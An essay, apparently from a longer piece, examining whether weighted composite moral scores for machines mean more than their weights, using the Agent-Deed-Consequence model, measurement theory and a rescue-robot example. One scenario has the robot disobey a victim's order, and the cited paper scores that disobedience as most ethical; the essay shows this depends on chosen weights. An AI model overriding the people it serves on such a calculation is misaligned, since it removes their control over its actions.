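# Composite moral scores: whether a number combining rules, virtue and outcomes means more than its weights

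## What a composite moral score is and what is being asked of it

A composite moral score is a single number for how good or bad an action is overall. To produce one, a person or a program rates the action separately on the rules it keeps or breaks, the character it shows and the outcomes it brings. Each of these ratings, called component scores, is multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts, and the products are added up. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into software, have proposed such scores for rescue robots, care robots, university admissions and bank loans. The scores are appealing because a program that has to choose between actions must compare them somehow, and numbers are easy to compare. But somebody has to choose the weights, and different weights can change which action scores highest, even if the ratings stay the same.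 This raises the question of whether the final number contains any moral information that did not come from the choice of weights.

The three ratings come from three families of moral theory. Deontologists hold that an action is right if it follows a moral rule or duty, and many of them think that some actions stay wrong whatever good they do. Kant, the best known of them, held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes alone. The most familiar kind are utilitarians, who count happiness or well-being. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), a paper on moral deliberation in artificial agents, points out that any consequentialist must say which outcomes count as good and for whom. Virtue ethicists start from the person who acts. They ask what someone of good character would do in the circumstances or, as the survey *Agentic Large Language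 Models* (2026) puts it, "what kind of person does one want to be?" Aristotle placed each virtue between two extremes, so that courage lies between recklessness and cowardice.

Rules, virtue and outcomes can lead to different judgments of the same act. In *Mathematical Formula Tackles Complex Moral Decision-Making in AI*, a press release from North Carolina State University, a nurse lies to a patient making obnoxious demands so that she can first treat another patient in more urgent need. A deontologist would focus on the lie, a consequentialist on the urgent patient's timely treatment, and a virtue ethicist on the nurse's motive. The release suggests that most people would find the lie acceptable.

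No strict adherent of any of these theories would recognise it in a component score. Kant did not think that a lie costs two points out of five, which enough good results could win back. Nor is adding the only way to combine the theories in a machine. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of existing systems, describes a hybrid that follows rules and turns to maximising utility only where the rules conflict. Such a system needs no weights, because the rules always come first. A composite moral score does need them:

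V = wA·A + wD·D + wC·C

Here A is the rating for the agent's character, D the rating for the deed (the rules) and C the rating for the consequences. The three weights wA, wD and wC are usually positive and sum to one. They set the exchange rate between components, which is how much of one makes up for the loss of one unit of another. If outcomes have a weight of 0.6 and character a weight of 0.2, one point of outcome makes up for the loss of three points of character.

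The formula comes from outside ethics. *Ethics2vec* (2025) lists the weighted sum among the methods of multi-criteria decision making, the study of choices with several objectives. People in that field also worry about incommensurability, the possibility that some values have no common scale.

### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

The letters A, D and C come from the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine published in 2014. It began as a psychological model. According to the project page, Pragmatic Health Ethics Research Unit's *The ADC of Moral Judgment*, people judge indirectly whether somebody deserves praise or blame, by answering easier questions about the virtue of the agent, the rightness of the deed and the goodness of the consequences, and combining the answers. Each of the three moral theories would then rest on one of these intuitions, which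 would explain why all three have some appeal. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recommends the model not only as a descriptive account of moral judgment but also as a normative one, suited to programming self-driving cars.

Pflanzer, Traylor and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, turned the model into arithmetic. An AI system rates a proposed course of action from 1 to 5 on each component, and the programmer or the user sets the three weights. The weighted sum can be at most 5, and a higher score means a better proposal. The formula evaluates proposals but does not generate them. Pflanzer and colleagues argue that adjustable weights accommodate many ethical outlooks and so avoid "development-stifling philosophical debate" about which single framework is best. That seems optimistic, because two people who disagree about whether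 outcomes matter more than duties will also disagree about how to set wC and wD.

The model has a formal version besides the weighted sum. NC State's *How to Make 'Smart City' Technologies Behave Ethically* (2025) reports that Daniel Shussett and Dubljević have restated it in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes a system that first weighs the three considerations and then uses deontic logic to determine what is obligatory, permissible or prohibited.

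Other papers propose similar sums. Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026), in *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, compute an "ethics score" from weights for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and try it on data about graduate admissions and loan applications. A clearly positive score marks an action as right, a clearly negative one marks it as wrong, and a score near zero marks it as morally grey. A user who wants consequentialist results might set the weights at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. For healthcare, Aijaz and colleagues suggest roughly 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, to imitate principlism, a bioethical approach based on a few general principles. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) uses the same form, with one term for each ethical prescript, and lets the weights change with the situation. *EEFA* (2026) gives AI agents a weighted score on five dimensions,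 such as privacy and harm avoidance, instead of the three theories. It advises against treating the scores as a substitute for domain-specific risk analysis.

### A robot in a collapsed building

The ADC formula is the clearest of these, and Pflanzer and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A building has partly collapsed, and the rest could fall at any moment. A rescue robot finds two people. One is conscious and in severe pain, with a leg stuck under debris, and the other is unconscious with a bleeding head wound. Two more victims lie deeper in the wreckage, but the robot cannot detect them.

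In Scenario 1 the robot amputates without asking for consent and gets both people out at once. They recover. It later turns out that the robot could have saved the other two if it had kept searching.

In Scenario 2 the robot obtains consent, amputates, and tells the conscious person that there may be more victims further in. The person orders it to take the two of them out first. The robot obeys, and the outcome is the same as in Scenario 1.

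In Scenario 3, the robot obtains consent, amputates and receives the same order, but it disobeys and keeps searching, which increases the risk to the two people it has already found. It finds the other two, and all four survive.

The first three rows below show Pflanzer and colleagues' ratings. The next two show the scores under their published weights, and the last two show the scores under weights added here for comparison.

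| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (A) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Deed (D) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Consequences (C) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Score with wA = 0.3, wD = 0.3, wC = 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Score with wA = 0.2, wD = 0.2, wC = 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Score with equal weights | 3.67 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Score with wA = 0.6, wD = 0.2, wC = 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

For Scenario 3 under the first set of weights, the sum is 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 1.2 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 4.4. The same calculation gives the other entries.

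Scenario 3 comes first under both printed sets of weights, and Pflanzer and colleagues conclude that a robot able to compute all three scenarios would find searching on to be the most ethical choice. Equal weights agree. The last row does not: there, the robot that obeys and leaves two people in the rubble outranks the robot that disobeys and gets everybody out. To find where the order turns, subtract one score from the other:

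V(Scenario 2) − V(Scenario 3) = wA·(5 − 4) + wD·(4 − 4) + wC·(3 − 5) = wA − 2wC

Scenario 2 beats Scenario 3 exactly when character has more than twice the weight of outcomes (wA > 2wC), and they tie at wA = 2wC. The deed doesn't affect the comparison, because it scores 4 in all three scenarios. Perhaps surprisingly, amputating without consent earns the same 4 as amputating with it. Both printed sets of weights give outcomes more weight than character, which the paper explains by the programmers' decision to make saving the most people the robot's main goal. Their agreement looks less impressive because both sets are well below the threshold of wA = 2wC and nobody tried a set above it.

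The paper also states the model's rule in words, but this verbal rule does not match the formula. Under the verbal rule, a moral judgment is positive if all three components are positive and negative if any of them is negative. A weighted sum, however, lets good ratings make up for bad ones. Consider a well-meant atrocity with very good consequences, rated 5 for character, 1 for the deed and 5 for consequences. With equal weights it scores 3.67, the same as Scenario 1, a rescue that Pflanzer and colleagues rate as fairly good on all three components. Yet under the verbal rule, the judgment of the atrocity is negative if a 1 counts as negative at all. A programmer who wanted to implement the verbal rule would have to use the lowest of the three ratings instead of their weighted sum.

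An earlier statement of the model is closer to a sum, though still not the same. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, predict a negative judgment when all the components are negative. They expect people to excuse one bad component if the other two are good, so good character and a good deed may excuse bad consequences. Whether a weighted sum agrees depends on the weights. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 give 3.4 under the printed weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which is above the middle of the scale. Under weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 they give 2.6, which is below it, because a component with more than half the weight can outweigh the other two. Sattler, Dubljević and Racine (2023), in the experimental paper *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, still treat it as an open question whether people combine the components by simple summation.

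### What kind of number a rating is

We have not yet established what the difference between a 3 and a 5 means. Measurement theory, the study of what we can infer about things from the numbers we assign to them, classifies scales by how much information their numbers carry.

Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale, on which only the order carries information. The positions are the same whether the winner was ahead by a second or by ten minutes. Temperature in degrees Celsius forms an interval scale, on which the relative size of differences also carries information. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is not twice 50, so it makes no sense to call a day at 20 degrees Celsius twice as warm as a day at 10. On a ratio scale, such as temperature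 in kelvins, which starts from absolute zero, ratios carry information too.

A permissible re-scoring is a change of numbers that keeps all the information a scale carries. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order. An interval scale allows multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale allows only multiplying by a positive number.

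This limits which calculations make sense. Suppose runner A finishes first and fourth in two races, and runner B finishes second in both. Their average positions are 2.5 and 2, so B looks better. If we relabel positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 10, 11 and 12, which keeps their order, the averages become 6.5 and 10, and A looks better. Cross-country meets add up finishing places to get a team score, but that is a rule of the sport, and nobody treats the total as a measurement of speed.

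Pflanzer and colleagues call their ratings "rankings", which suggests an ordinal scale, but they multiply and add them, which requires at least an interval scale. In a note under their table, they call the ratings arbitrary and add that "no scale is provided". The choice of numbers affects the result, because the 2 in the condition wA > 2wC is the gap between ratings of 3 and 5 for consequences. If only the order of the ratings matters, Scenario 3 could have a 4 for consequences instead of a 5, and Scenario 2 would then win whenever character had more weight than outcomes.

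### Three complaints about the weights

People who distrust composite scores tend to say that it all depends on the weights. They can mean quite different objections by this, and answering one may not answer the others.

The ranking a composite score produces can depend on the units of its components. If consequences in the robot example are measured as the percentage of victims saved, the ratings of 3, 3 and 5 become 50, 50 and 100, which is a permissible re-scoring on an interval scale. With the weights still at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, Scenario 3 now beats Scenario 2 by 23.2 to 13.8, where before it lost by 4.2 to 4.4. The ranking therefore fails the test of invariance, which requires a claim made with the score to stay true under every permissible re-scoring. A defender can answer that the weight for consequences should have been divided by 25 when the unit changed, and that correction does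 restore the old order. But then a weight of 0.2 has meaning only relative to the unit used for consequences, and cannot by itself show how important outcomes are.

A second complaint is that the result might be fragile, because another equally sensible weighting might reverse it. The corresponding test is robustness, which requires a claim to hold for all weights or for a range that its defender states. "Scenario 3 is best" holds as long as character has less than twice the weight of outcomes. "Scenario 2 is better than Scenario 1" holds whenever character has any weight, because the two scenarios differ only in character. Anyone can accept that second claim without knowing what the right weights are, or whether there are any.

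The third complaint, and I think it fair to call it the deepest, is that nobody could ever be wrong about the weights.

A composite moral score means more than its weights if the weights are answerable, meaning that some fact or judgment independent of the score could show them to be mistaken. The score's dependence on its weights is then harmless. A shop bill, for example, is a sum of quantities weighted by prices. The total changes whenever the prices do, but it is still meaningful because a wrong price can be corrected from the price list.

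It is much less clear what moral weights could be checked against. Aijaz and colleagues note that another user might map the features of their data to moral concepts differently without being wrong, and they leave the weights adjustable for the same reason. Pflanzer and colleagues give two answers. They write that the weights ideally represent those "that we as humans assign to each component", in which case a survey could show that a programmer had misjudged what people think, but not that people are right. Yet they also let the programmer or user set the weights, and a user who simply enters a preference cannot get them wrong. They also want a human overseer to justify the chosen weights, which makes sense only if a justification can fail.

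## How rules, character and outcomes are turned into numbers

Adding up weighted ratings requires at least an interval scale, and moral theories differ in whether they can supply one. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book about how to act without knowing which moral theory is right, has one chapter on theories that only rank options and another on theories that place them on an interval scale.

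### Outcomes

A rescue robot can count survivors, but the count alone does not measure how good an outcome is. Saving four people may be twice as good as saving two, or somewhat less. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, measures this with gambles, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s. If four people are in danger, the death of all four has a utility of 0 and the survival of all four has a utility of 1. Somebody then says what chance of saving all four, with everybody dying otherwise, would be exactly as good as saving two for certain. That chance is the utility they give to saving two, whether it is 0.5 or 0.7.

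Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and the comparisons must be transitive, so that whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both gambles must not change which one the person prefers. No outcome may be so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every gain. Such a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale can be chosen freely, so utilities form an interval scale. *Decision theory* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2020) treats expected utility as the dominant theory of choice under uncertainty.

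On a scale from 1 to 5, a utility of 0.5 becomes 3, which matches the published rating for saving two victims of four, and a utility of 0.7 becomes 3.8. Using 3.8 instead of 3 shrinks the gap between the outcomes of Scenarios 2 and 3 from 2 points to 1.2. Scenario 2 then scores higher overall if character has more than 1.2 times the weight of outcomes, rather than more than twice the weight. Yet the person who insisted on 0.7 may believe that four lives are worth exactly twice as much as two, but dislike gambling with them. The method cannot distinguish this aversion to risk from a judgement about how much the lives are worth. Reading utilities as degrees of goodness therefore requires an assumption that the theorem does not supply.

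The published rating of 5 for Scenario 3 also relies on hindsight, because it reflects the survival of all four victims, which the robot could not know when it chose. Suppose that searching on saves everybody with probability q and otherwise kills everybody, and that leaving at once is certain to save two. The expected consequences rating for searching is then 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Scenario 3 scores 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.4(1 + 4q) = 2.8 + 1.6q, against 3.9 for Scenario 2. Searching scores higher only if q is above roughly 0.69, and a robot with no sign of further victims would have little reason to estimate q to be that high.

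### Rules

Many deontological theories only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, so any two numbers in the right order can represent the two categories. One programmer might rate permitted acts 5 and forbidden acts 1, while another might rate them 5 and 4. With wD at 0.3, breaking a rule lowers the score by 1.2 points under the first coding and 0.3 points under the second. The theory doesn't determine the gap between the two numbers, so the choice of coding affects the score in the same way as the choice of weight.

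Some deontologists grade wrongs. W. D. Ross held that we have several duties that can conflict, such as keeping promises and helping others, and that some are more stringent than others. Most people would also call murder worse than theft and theft worse than a white lie. This order of seriousness does not determine how many thefts are as bad as a murder.

Programmers have three main ways to build in a constraint, a rule that forbids an act even when the act would do good. The methods differ in what a robot would do if it could either save five people without breaking any rule or save twelve by killing a bystander.

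With a finite penalty, the programmer subtracts a fixed amount for breaking the rule. If the penalty for killing the bystander equals ten lives, that option scores 12 − 10 = 2 against 5, and the robot saves the five. It would kill the bystander if doing so saved more than fifteen people. A finite penalty fits easily into a weighted sum, but it allows the rule to be outweighed if enough lives are saved, and nobody who believes in absolute prohibitions would accept that.

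A threshold keeps the rule in full force until the stakes are high enough, then lifts it. If the rule lapses whenever an act saves more than ten people, a robot that can save twelve people by killing a bystander will do so. A penalty of ten lives would have prevented the killing. No fixed weight reproduces this behaviour, because the rule's weight depends on the outcome. Defenders of thresholds also have to explain why the line is at ten rather than nine.

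Under lexical priority, the robot compares options by the rule first and looks at outcomes only to break ties. It never kills the bystander, however many people that would save. The hybrid machines mentioned earlier, which maximise utility only where their rules conflict, work similarly. A weighted sum can imitate lexical priority on a short scale, such as whole-number ratings from 1 to 5. A one-point difference in the deed rating then outweighs any differences in the other two ratings as long as wD > 4wA + 4wC, which means a deed weight above 0.8 when the weights sum to one. But if C counts lives without an upper limit, no finite deed weight is large enough.

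A score can treat a rule as absolute by giving violations an infinite penalty, but this causes trouble when it is uncertain whether an act breaks the rule. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him. An absolutist who forbids killing the innocent may allow shooting a would-be murderer, but nobody knows whether the skier is acting on purpose. If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-million chance that he is innocent makes the expected loss from shooting him infinite, so the absolutist must let the ten people die. An equally absolute ban on punishing the innocent would close every criminal court, because any conviction could be mistaken.

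The absolutist could allow the shot if the probability that the skier is guilty exceeds some threshold, say 0.95. Jackson and Smith respond by adding a second skier, who threatens another ten people. Suppose each skier has an independent 0.96 probability of being guilty. Each shot is then permissible, but the probability that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, so shooting both is forbidden. The absolutist could judge each shot separately, but would then have to say whether it is permissible to press a single button that fires at both.

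Finite penalties avoid this. If killing an innocent person counts as the loss of fifty lives, a shot with a 0.04 chance of doing so has an expected penalty of two lives and saves ten, and two shots have an expected penalty of four and save twenty. But the prohibition is then no longer absolute. Daniel Nolan, in *What Would Lewis Do?*, reports that philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is for non-consequentialist ethics. It matters to many of them, since fewer than 24 per cent of the professional philosophers in a 2009 survey he mentions accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

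### Character

Virtue ethicists hold that a nurse who lies to reach a more urgent patient shows a different character from one who tells the same lie out of spite, even if the result is the same. One of them, Rosalind Hursthouse, connected character to action by proposing that an act is right if a virtuous agent would characteristically do it in the circumstances.

Hursthouse's test gives a yes or a no for a particular act. More than one option can pass, because she allows that two virtuous people may resolve the same dilemma differently and both act well. The test does not show how much worse one failure is than another. If a virtuous rescuer would ask for consent before amputating, then amputating without asking and walking away from the victims both fail, although walking away is worse. The test also does not help much when no virtuous person would have got into the situation, as when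 somebody has promised marriage to two people.

It is not clear that a robot has motives to assess. The published character ratings in the rescue example describe conduct instead. Scenario 2 is rated 5 because the robot gave aid, obeyed orders and told the victim about the alternative.

Virtue can be scored by degree if one uses more weights. Ralph Wedgwood (2023), in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, sets out to combine the idea of expected value with ethical theory. Andy Egan (2023), in *Comments on Ralph Wedgwood*, summarises the proposal as evaluating an act by several distinct virtues, then combining the results with a weight for each virtue. Suppose the lie told by the nurse to reach the urgent patient rates 1 for honesty and 5 for compassion. Equal weights give her a 3 for character. Weights of 0.8 for honesty and 0.2 for compassion give 1.8, and the reverse gives 4.2. If a composite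 score then includes A = 4.2, that rating depends largely on a choice of weights that the outer formula doesn't show.

### Writing every theory as a ranking of outcomes

If rules and virtues could be translated into outcomes, a single scale could cover all three. Philosophers call this translation consequentializing. It involves describing outcomes more fully, so that the outcome of a lie includes the fact that somebody lied. A theory that forbids lying then becomes one that ranks outcomes containing lies below outcomes without them.

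A harder case is a rule against killing one innocent person even to stop other people from killing five. If a killing is equally bad whoever commits it, five are worse than one, and the translated theory would recommend killing the one. The translation therefore has to rank outcomes from the agent's own position. In my ranking, my killing one person is worse than others killing five, and each of those others has a different ranking.

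James Dreier argued in 1993 that rankings of this sort can accommodate moral theories in general, and Douglas Portmore later defended the claim that every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Campbell Brown disagreed in *Consequentialize This* (2011). On his definition, a consequentialist theory uses the same ranking for every agent, always leaves at least one option that is not wrong, and gives verdicts across different sets of options that a single ranking could produce. Some theories break these conditions. For example, a theory that allows tragic dilemmas says that every option is sometimes wrong, but a ranking of a finite set of options always has at least one at the top. Part of this dispute is about the word "consequentialist", since Dreier and Portmore let the ranking vary with the agent and Brown doesn't.

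It hardly matters for a composite score who is right, because even a successful translation produces only a ranking. If killing is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than lying, the three could score −3, −2 and −1, or −100, −2 and −1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would fix the sizes if the theory specified what chance of killing is as bad as a theft that is certain to happen. An absolutist may well answer that any chance of killing, however small, is worse. The method then yields no finite utility for killing, because it requires that no outcome be so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every gain.

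Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) argue in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of the non-consequentialist theories, but that other versions fit less easily. They also ask whether a model that picks the right acts would capture what motivates the theory.

### One fact in several ratings

If a lie has already lowered the rating for outcomes, a separate rating for rules counts it again. Character can be counted twice too. In *Beyond Action*, Toby Ord argues that consequentialists should also judge motives, character and decision methods by their consequences, and that the resulting theory captures many of the intuitions that draw people to deontology and virtue ethics. A thorough consequentialist's rating for outcomes (C) would then already include much of what the ratings for character (A) and rules (D) are supposed to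 add.

The rescue example has this problem even without any philosophical translation. Pflanzer and colleagues justify the 4 for amputating without consent on the grounds that the robot used the most efficient method of possibly saving both people, which concerns the outcome. They explain the equal 4 for Scenario 2, where the robot did obtain consent, by saying that it "did not save more people", which also concerns the outcome. Consent could therefore disappear from the ratings because a good result made up for its absence in one scenario, while in the other a worse result than the robot might have achieved offset the credit for obtaining it. Both adjustments took place inside D, before any weight was applied.

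When outcomes leak into the rating for rules, the stated weights are no longer the real ones. Suppose that D is really a pure rating for rules, R, plus half of C. The score becomes

V = wA·A + wD·(R + 0.5C) + wC·C = wA·A + wD·R + (wC + 0.5wD)·C

If the programmer sets wD at 0.3 and wC at 0.4, each point of C adds 0.55 to the score rather than 0.4.

Double counting can also change a ranking. In Scenario 3 the robot loses a point for character because it disobeys an order. Disobedience is at least as much a matter of rules, so another rater could reasonably take a point off D as well. With equal weights, Scenario 3 would then drop from 4.33 to 4.00 and tie with Scenario 2.

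Some overlaps are justified. A brave rescue can show good character and also save lives, and these may be two separate reasons to praise it. *MTEST11* (Khan and Prithula, 2026), a framework that grades policy proposals by eleven ethical theories, deliberately includes theories that overlap, such as Rawls's theory of justice and social contract theory, which both deal with fairness. Khan and Prithula call this moral triangulation. Surveyors triangulate by taking bearings from different places, so that one bearing can expose an error in another. When a policy scores badly on two theories because of the same unfairness, and for much the same reason, the two scores offer less of a check on each other, and adding them counts the unfairness twice.

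Researchers can measure how much ratings overlap in practice. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, had several language models rate 42,501 everyday dilemmas from the internet forum Reddit on five moral concepts. The combined ratings for justice and virtue had a correlation of about 0.83, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Even the least similar pair, deontology and utilitarianism, had a correlation of about 0.55. Some of this overlap may be an artefact, because each model gave all its ratings for a dilemma in a single answer.

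### What the numbers in published systems measure

Several research groups have automated the ratings. Their numbers look alike but measure different things, and two examples help show the difference. Pocketing a colleague's pen is clearly wrong but hardly matters. People disagree about whether a doctor may end a suffering patient's life at the patient's request, but most who think it wrong think it gravely wrong. On their view, a measure of wrongness should rate the doctor's act as far worse than the theft.

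Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained three versions of a fairly small language model, one for each family of theory. For deontology, the score is the probability the model assigns to the act being permissible, which is a measure of confidence. Such a model might give the pen a 0.01 chance of being permissible and the doctor's act a 0.4 chance, which makes the pen the worse offence by a wide margin. Takeshita and colleagues recognise that a probability is not a degree of choiceworthiness (how strongly a moral theory favours an option), and they propose treating the numbers from ordinal theories as ordinal. This doesn't fix the example, because the scores already rank the two acts in the wrong order.

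Their other two scores each measure something different. For virtue, the program picks the most likely of 695 character words for the act and looks up that word's emotional tone in a dictionary. For utilitarianism, the model outputs a number learned from people's judgments of well-being. Takeshita and colleagues point out that those people considered only the person described in the sentence, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone affected.

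Takeshita and colleagues then combined the three scores by maximising expected choiceworthiness, a method from the philosophy of moral uncertainty, with equal weight for each theory. The combination matched everyday moral judgments in 82.3 per cent of test cases, against 71.5 to 77.1 per cent for the single models. It is therefore better at sorting acts into acceptable and unacceptable, a task that suits confidence scores, but this does not show that the scores measure how bad an act is.

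Yuan and colleagues asked language models to represent a wide range of people's thoughts and estimate, as a percentage for each concept, how likely the public is to see a behaviour as moral. They also asked for a separate overall percentage, which the model gives directly, without stated weights. These answers are forecasts of how many people would agree. If 95 per cent of people would condemn the theft of the pen and 50 per cent the doctor's act, the theft again gets the worse score. In the main text, however, Yuan and colleagues describe the same number as the degree to which a model finds the behaviour acceptable. They then combine the models' answers into a third quantity, the probability that the behaviour is "acceptable" when behaviours are sorted into two classes.

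The models also used the percentages differently. Among cases that the combined judgment classed as immoral, the average rating was 0.27 from GPT-3.5 and 0.42 from GPT-4o mini. So a rating of 0.42 was typical of immoral behaviour for GPT-4o mini, but about halfway between the immoral and acceptable averages for GPT-3.5. In a check on 400 cases, the combined yes-or-no judgments matched those of human raters 56 per cent of the time for deontology and 61 per cent for utilitarianism. Agreement was higher in cases the humans thought were clear. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence with shared patterns of judgment and do not claim to find moral truth.

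For each theory, MTEST11 gives a proposal one of seven verbal grades, which can be coded from +3 to −3: direct, indirect or conditional support, neutrality, and conditional, indirect or direct opposition. The grading procedure first looks for a direct match between the proposal and something the theory endorses or condemns. Failing that, it looks for consequences that match, and then for conditions under which they would. The size of the number therefore measures how short the argument from the theory to the grade is. A deontologist who explicitly condemns theft and killing directly opposes both the pen thief and the doctor, so each gets −3, while a policy that leads to a catastrophe in several steps would get only −2.

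The grades are also hard to reproduce, even within Khan and Prithula's own report. For the proposal that the AI industry regulate itself, six of the eleven grades in the summary table differ from those in the detailed explanations. If ordinal grades can be added at all, adding them with equal weights gives +1 from the summary and −4 from the explanations, so the proposal passes on the first set of grades and fails on the second.

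*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives each case a degree of membership in consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. The language model DeepSeek V3 assigned the degrees for 450 cases. A high number for deontology means that duties and principles best explain the decision, whichever way it went. A doctor who refuses a patient's request out of duty and one who grants it out of respect for the patient's rights could both be mostly deontological. The paper uses these numbers to describe moral reasoning and does not propose adding them into a verdict. Because the three degrees always sum to one, putting them into the ADC formula with equal weights would give every act, whether a rescue or a massacre, a score of exactly one third.

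## Whether the component scores can be added at all

Anyone who proposes a composite moral score needs to explain what it means to add a point of character to a point of outcome. A similar problem arose in the 1930s, when a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure a sensation. Its final report concentrated on a scale of loudness, which, like ratings of character, rests on human judgment. One of the 19 members argued that a numerical law about sensations is meaningless until somebody explains what adding sensations would be.

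Stevens (1946), who had helped build the loudness scale, answered the committee in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He proposed classifying scales by the re-scorings they allow, which gives the ordinal, interval and ratio scales described earlier. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divided justifying a scale into two tasks. Whoever proposes the scale must show that relations between the numbers match relations between the things, so that, for example, a heavier object always gets a larger number. They must also determine how much freedom they had in choosing the numbers, which means finding the permissible re-scorings.

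This freedom determines which statements about the numbers are meaningful. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness and Three-Valued Logic*, Patrick Suppes made invariance the criterion, so a numerical statement is not empirically meaningful if its truth changes from one permissible scale to another. Fred Roberts's version, quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, covers every scale that a statement involves, and a composite moral score involves three. A meaningful statement can still be false. Roberts's example, in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*, is the claim that he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo, which is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight.

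### Recoding the rescue

Consider the statement that Scenario 3, in which the robot disobeys and saves all four victims, scores higher than Scenario 2, in which it obeys and saves two. At equal weights the published ratings make it true, by 4.33 to 4.00. Now suppose that the grades for outcomes carry only order. A programmer may then replace the grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 3, 4.6, 4.8 and 5, because better outcomes still get larger numbers. The outcome of Scenario 2 goes from 3 to 4.6, and the outcome of Scenario 3 stays at 5:

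Scenario 2: (5 + 4 + 4.6) / 3 = 4.53

Scenario 3: (4 + 4 + 5) / 3 = 4.33

The ranking flips, although the weights, the facts and the order of the grades are unchanged. So if the outcome grades are ordinal, the claim that Scenario 3 scores higher is not meaningful. The published weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give the same reversal, by 4.54 to 4.40. Under weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, Scenario 3 still scores higher, by 4.60 to 4.56.

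Someone could sincerely hold the new grades, even though they look contrived. On the gamble method, a person who rates saving two victims out of four at 4.6 would give up two certain rescues only for at least a 0.9 chance of saving all four. That is cautious, but hardly absurd in a rescuer. If the outcome ratings really came from such gambles, the gaps between grades would carry information, so the recoding would no longer be permissible and the programmer would have to find out whether 3 or 4.6 was right.

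Choosing the grades works like choosing a weight, as did choosing the codes for permitted and forbidden acts. The recoding shrinks the gap between the outcome scores of Scenarios 2 and 3 from 2 points to 0.4, which affects this comparison exactly as cutting the outcome weight to a fifth of its value would.

### What each rule of combination needs

Environmental economists have the same problem when they combine several kinds of pollution in one index. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, gives an example from the Netherlands. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average of the two figures falls from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have decreased. But a kiloton of phosphorus over-fertilises soil and water about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so an analyst could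 equally state the phosphorus load as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, and pollution seems to have increased. If the analyst instead multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, the result falls in either unit, from 253.5 to 249.0 with phosphorus and from 801.6 to 787.4 with nitrogen.

A little algebra shows why. With a weighted sum, option x beats option y when

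wA(Ax − Ay) + wD(Dx − Dy) + wC(Cx − Cy) > 0

Adding a constant to every character rating changes nothing, because the constant cancels out of Ax − Ay. Multiplying all three components by the same positive number k multiplies the whole left side by k and leaves its sign alone. But if the components have separate units, somebody may multiply them by different positive numbers kA, kD and kC. The condition becomes

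wA·kA(Ax − Ay) + wD·kD(Dx − Dy) + wC·kC(Cx − Cy) > 0

Changing the unit of one component has the same effect as changing its weight, which may change the result. A weighted sum therefore needs a unit that all the components share, though it doesn't need a shared zero.

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the components after raising each one to the power of its weight:

G = A^wA × D^wD × C^wC

Changing the units of the three components, even by different factors, multiplies every option's G by the same number, kA^wA × kD^wD × kC^wC, so the options keep their order. Adding a constant to one component doesn't affect every option's G by the same factor, so it can change their order. The geometric mean therefore doesn't need a common unit, but each component needs a real zero.

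Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which rules for combining scores preserve the ranking under which kinds of re-scoring, and Welsch restates their results. The table applies these results to moral components and adds two rows for ratings that give only an order.

| What the ratings carry | Permissible re-scoring | A rule that survives | Does a weighted sum survive? |
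|---|---|---|---|
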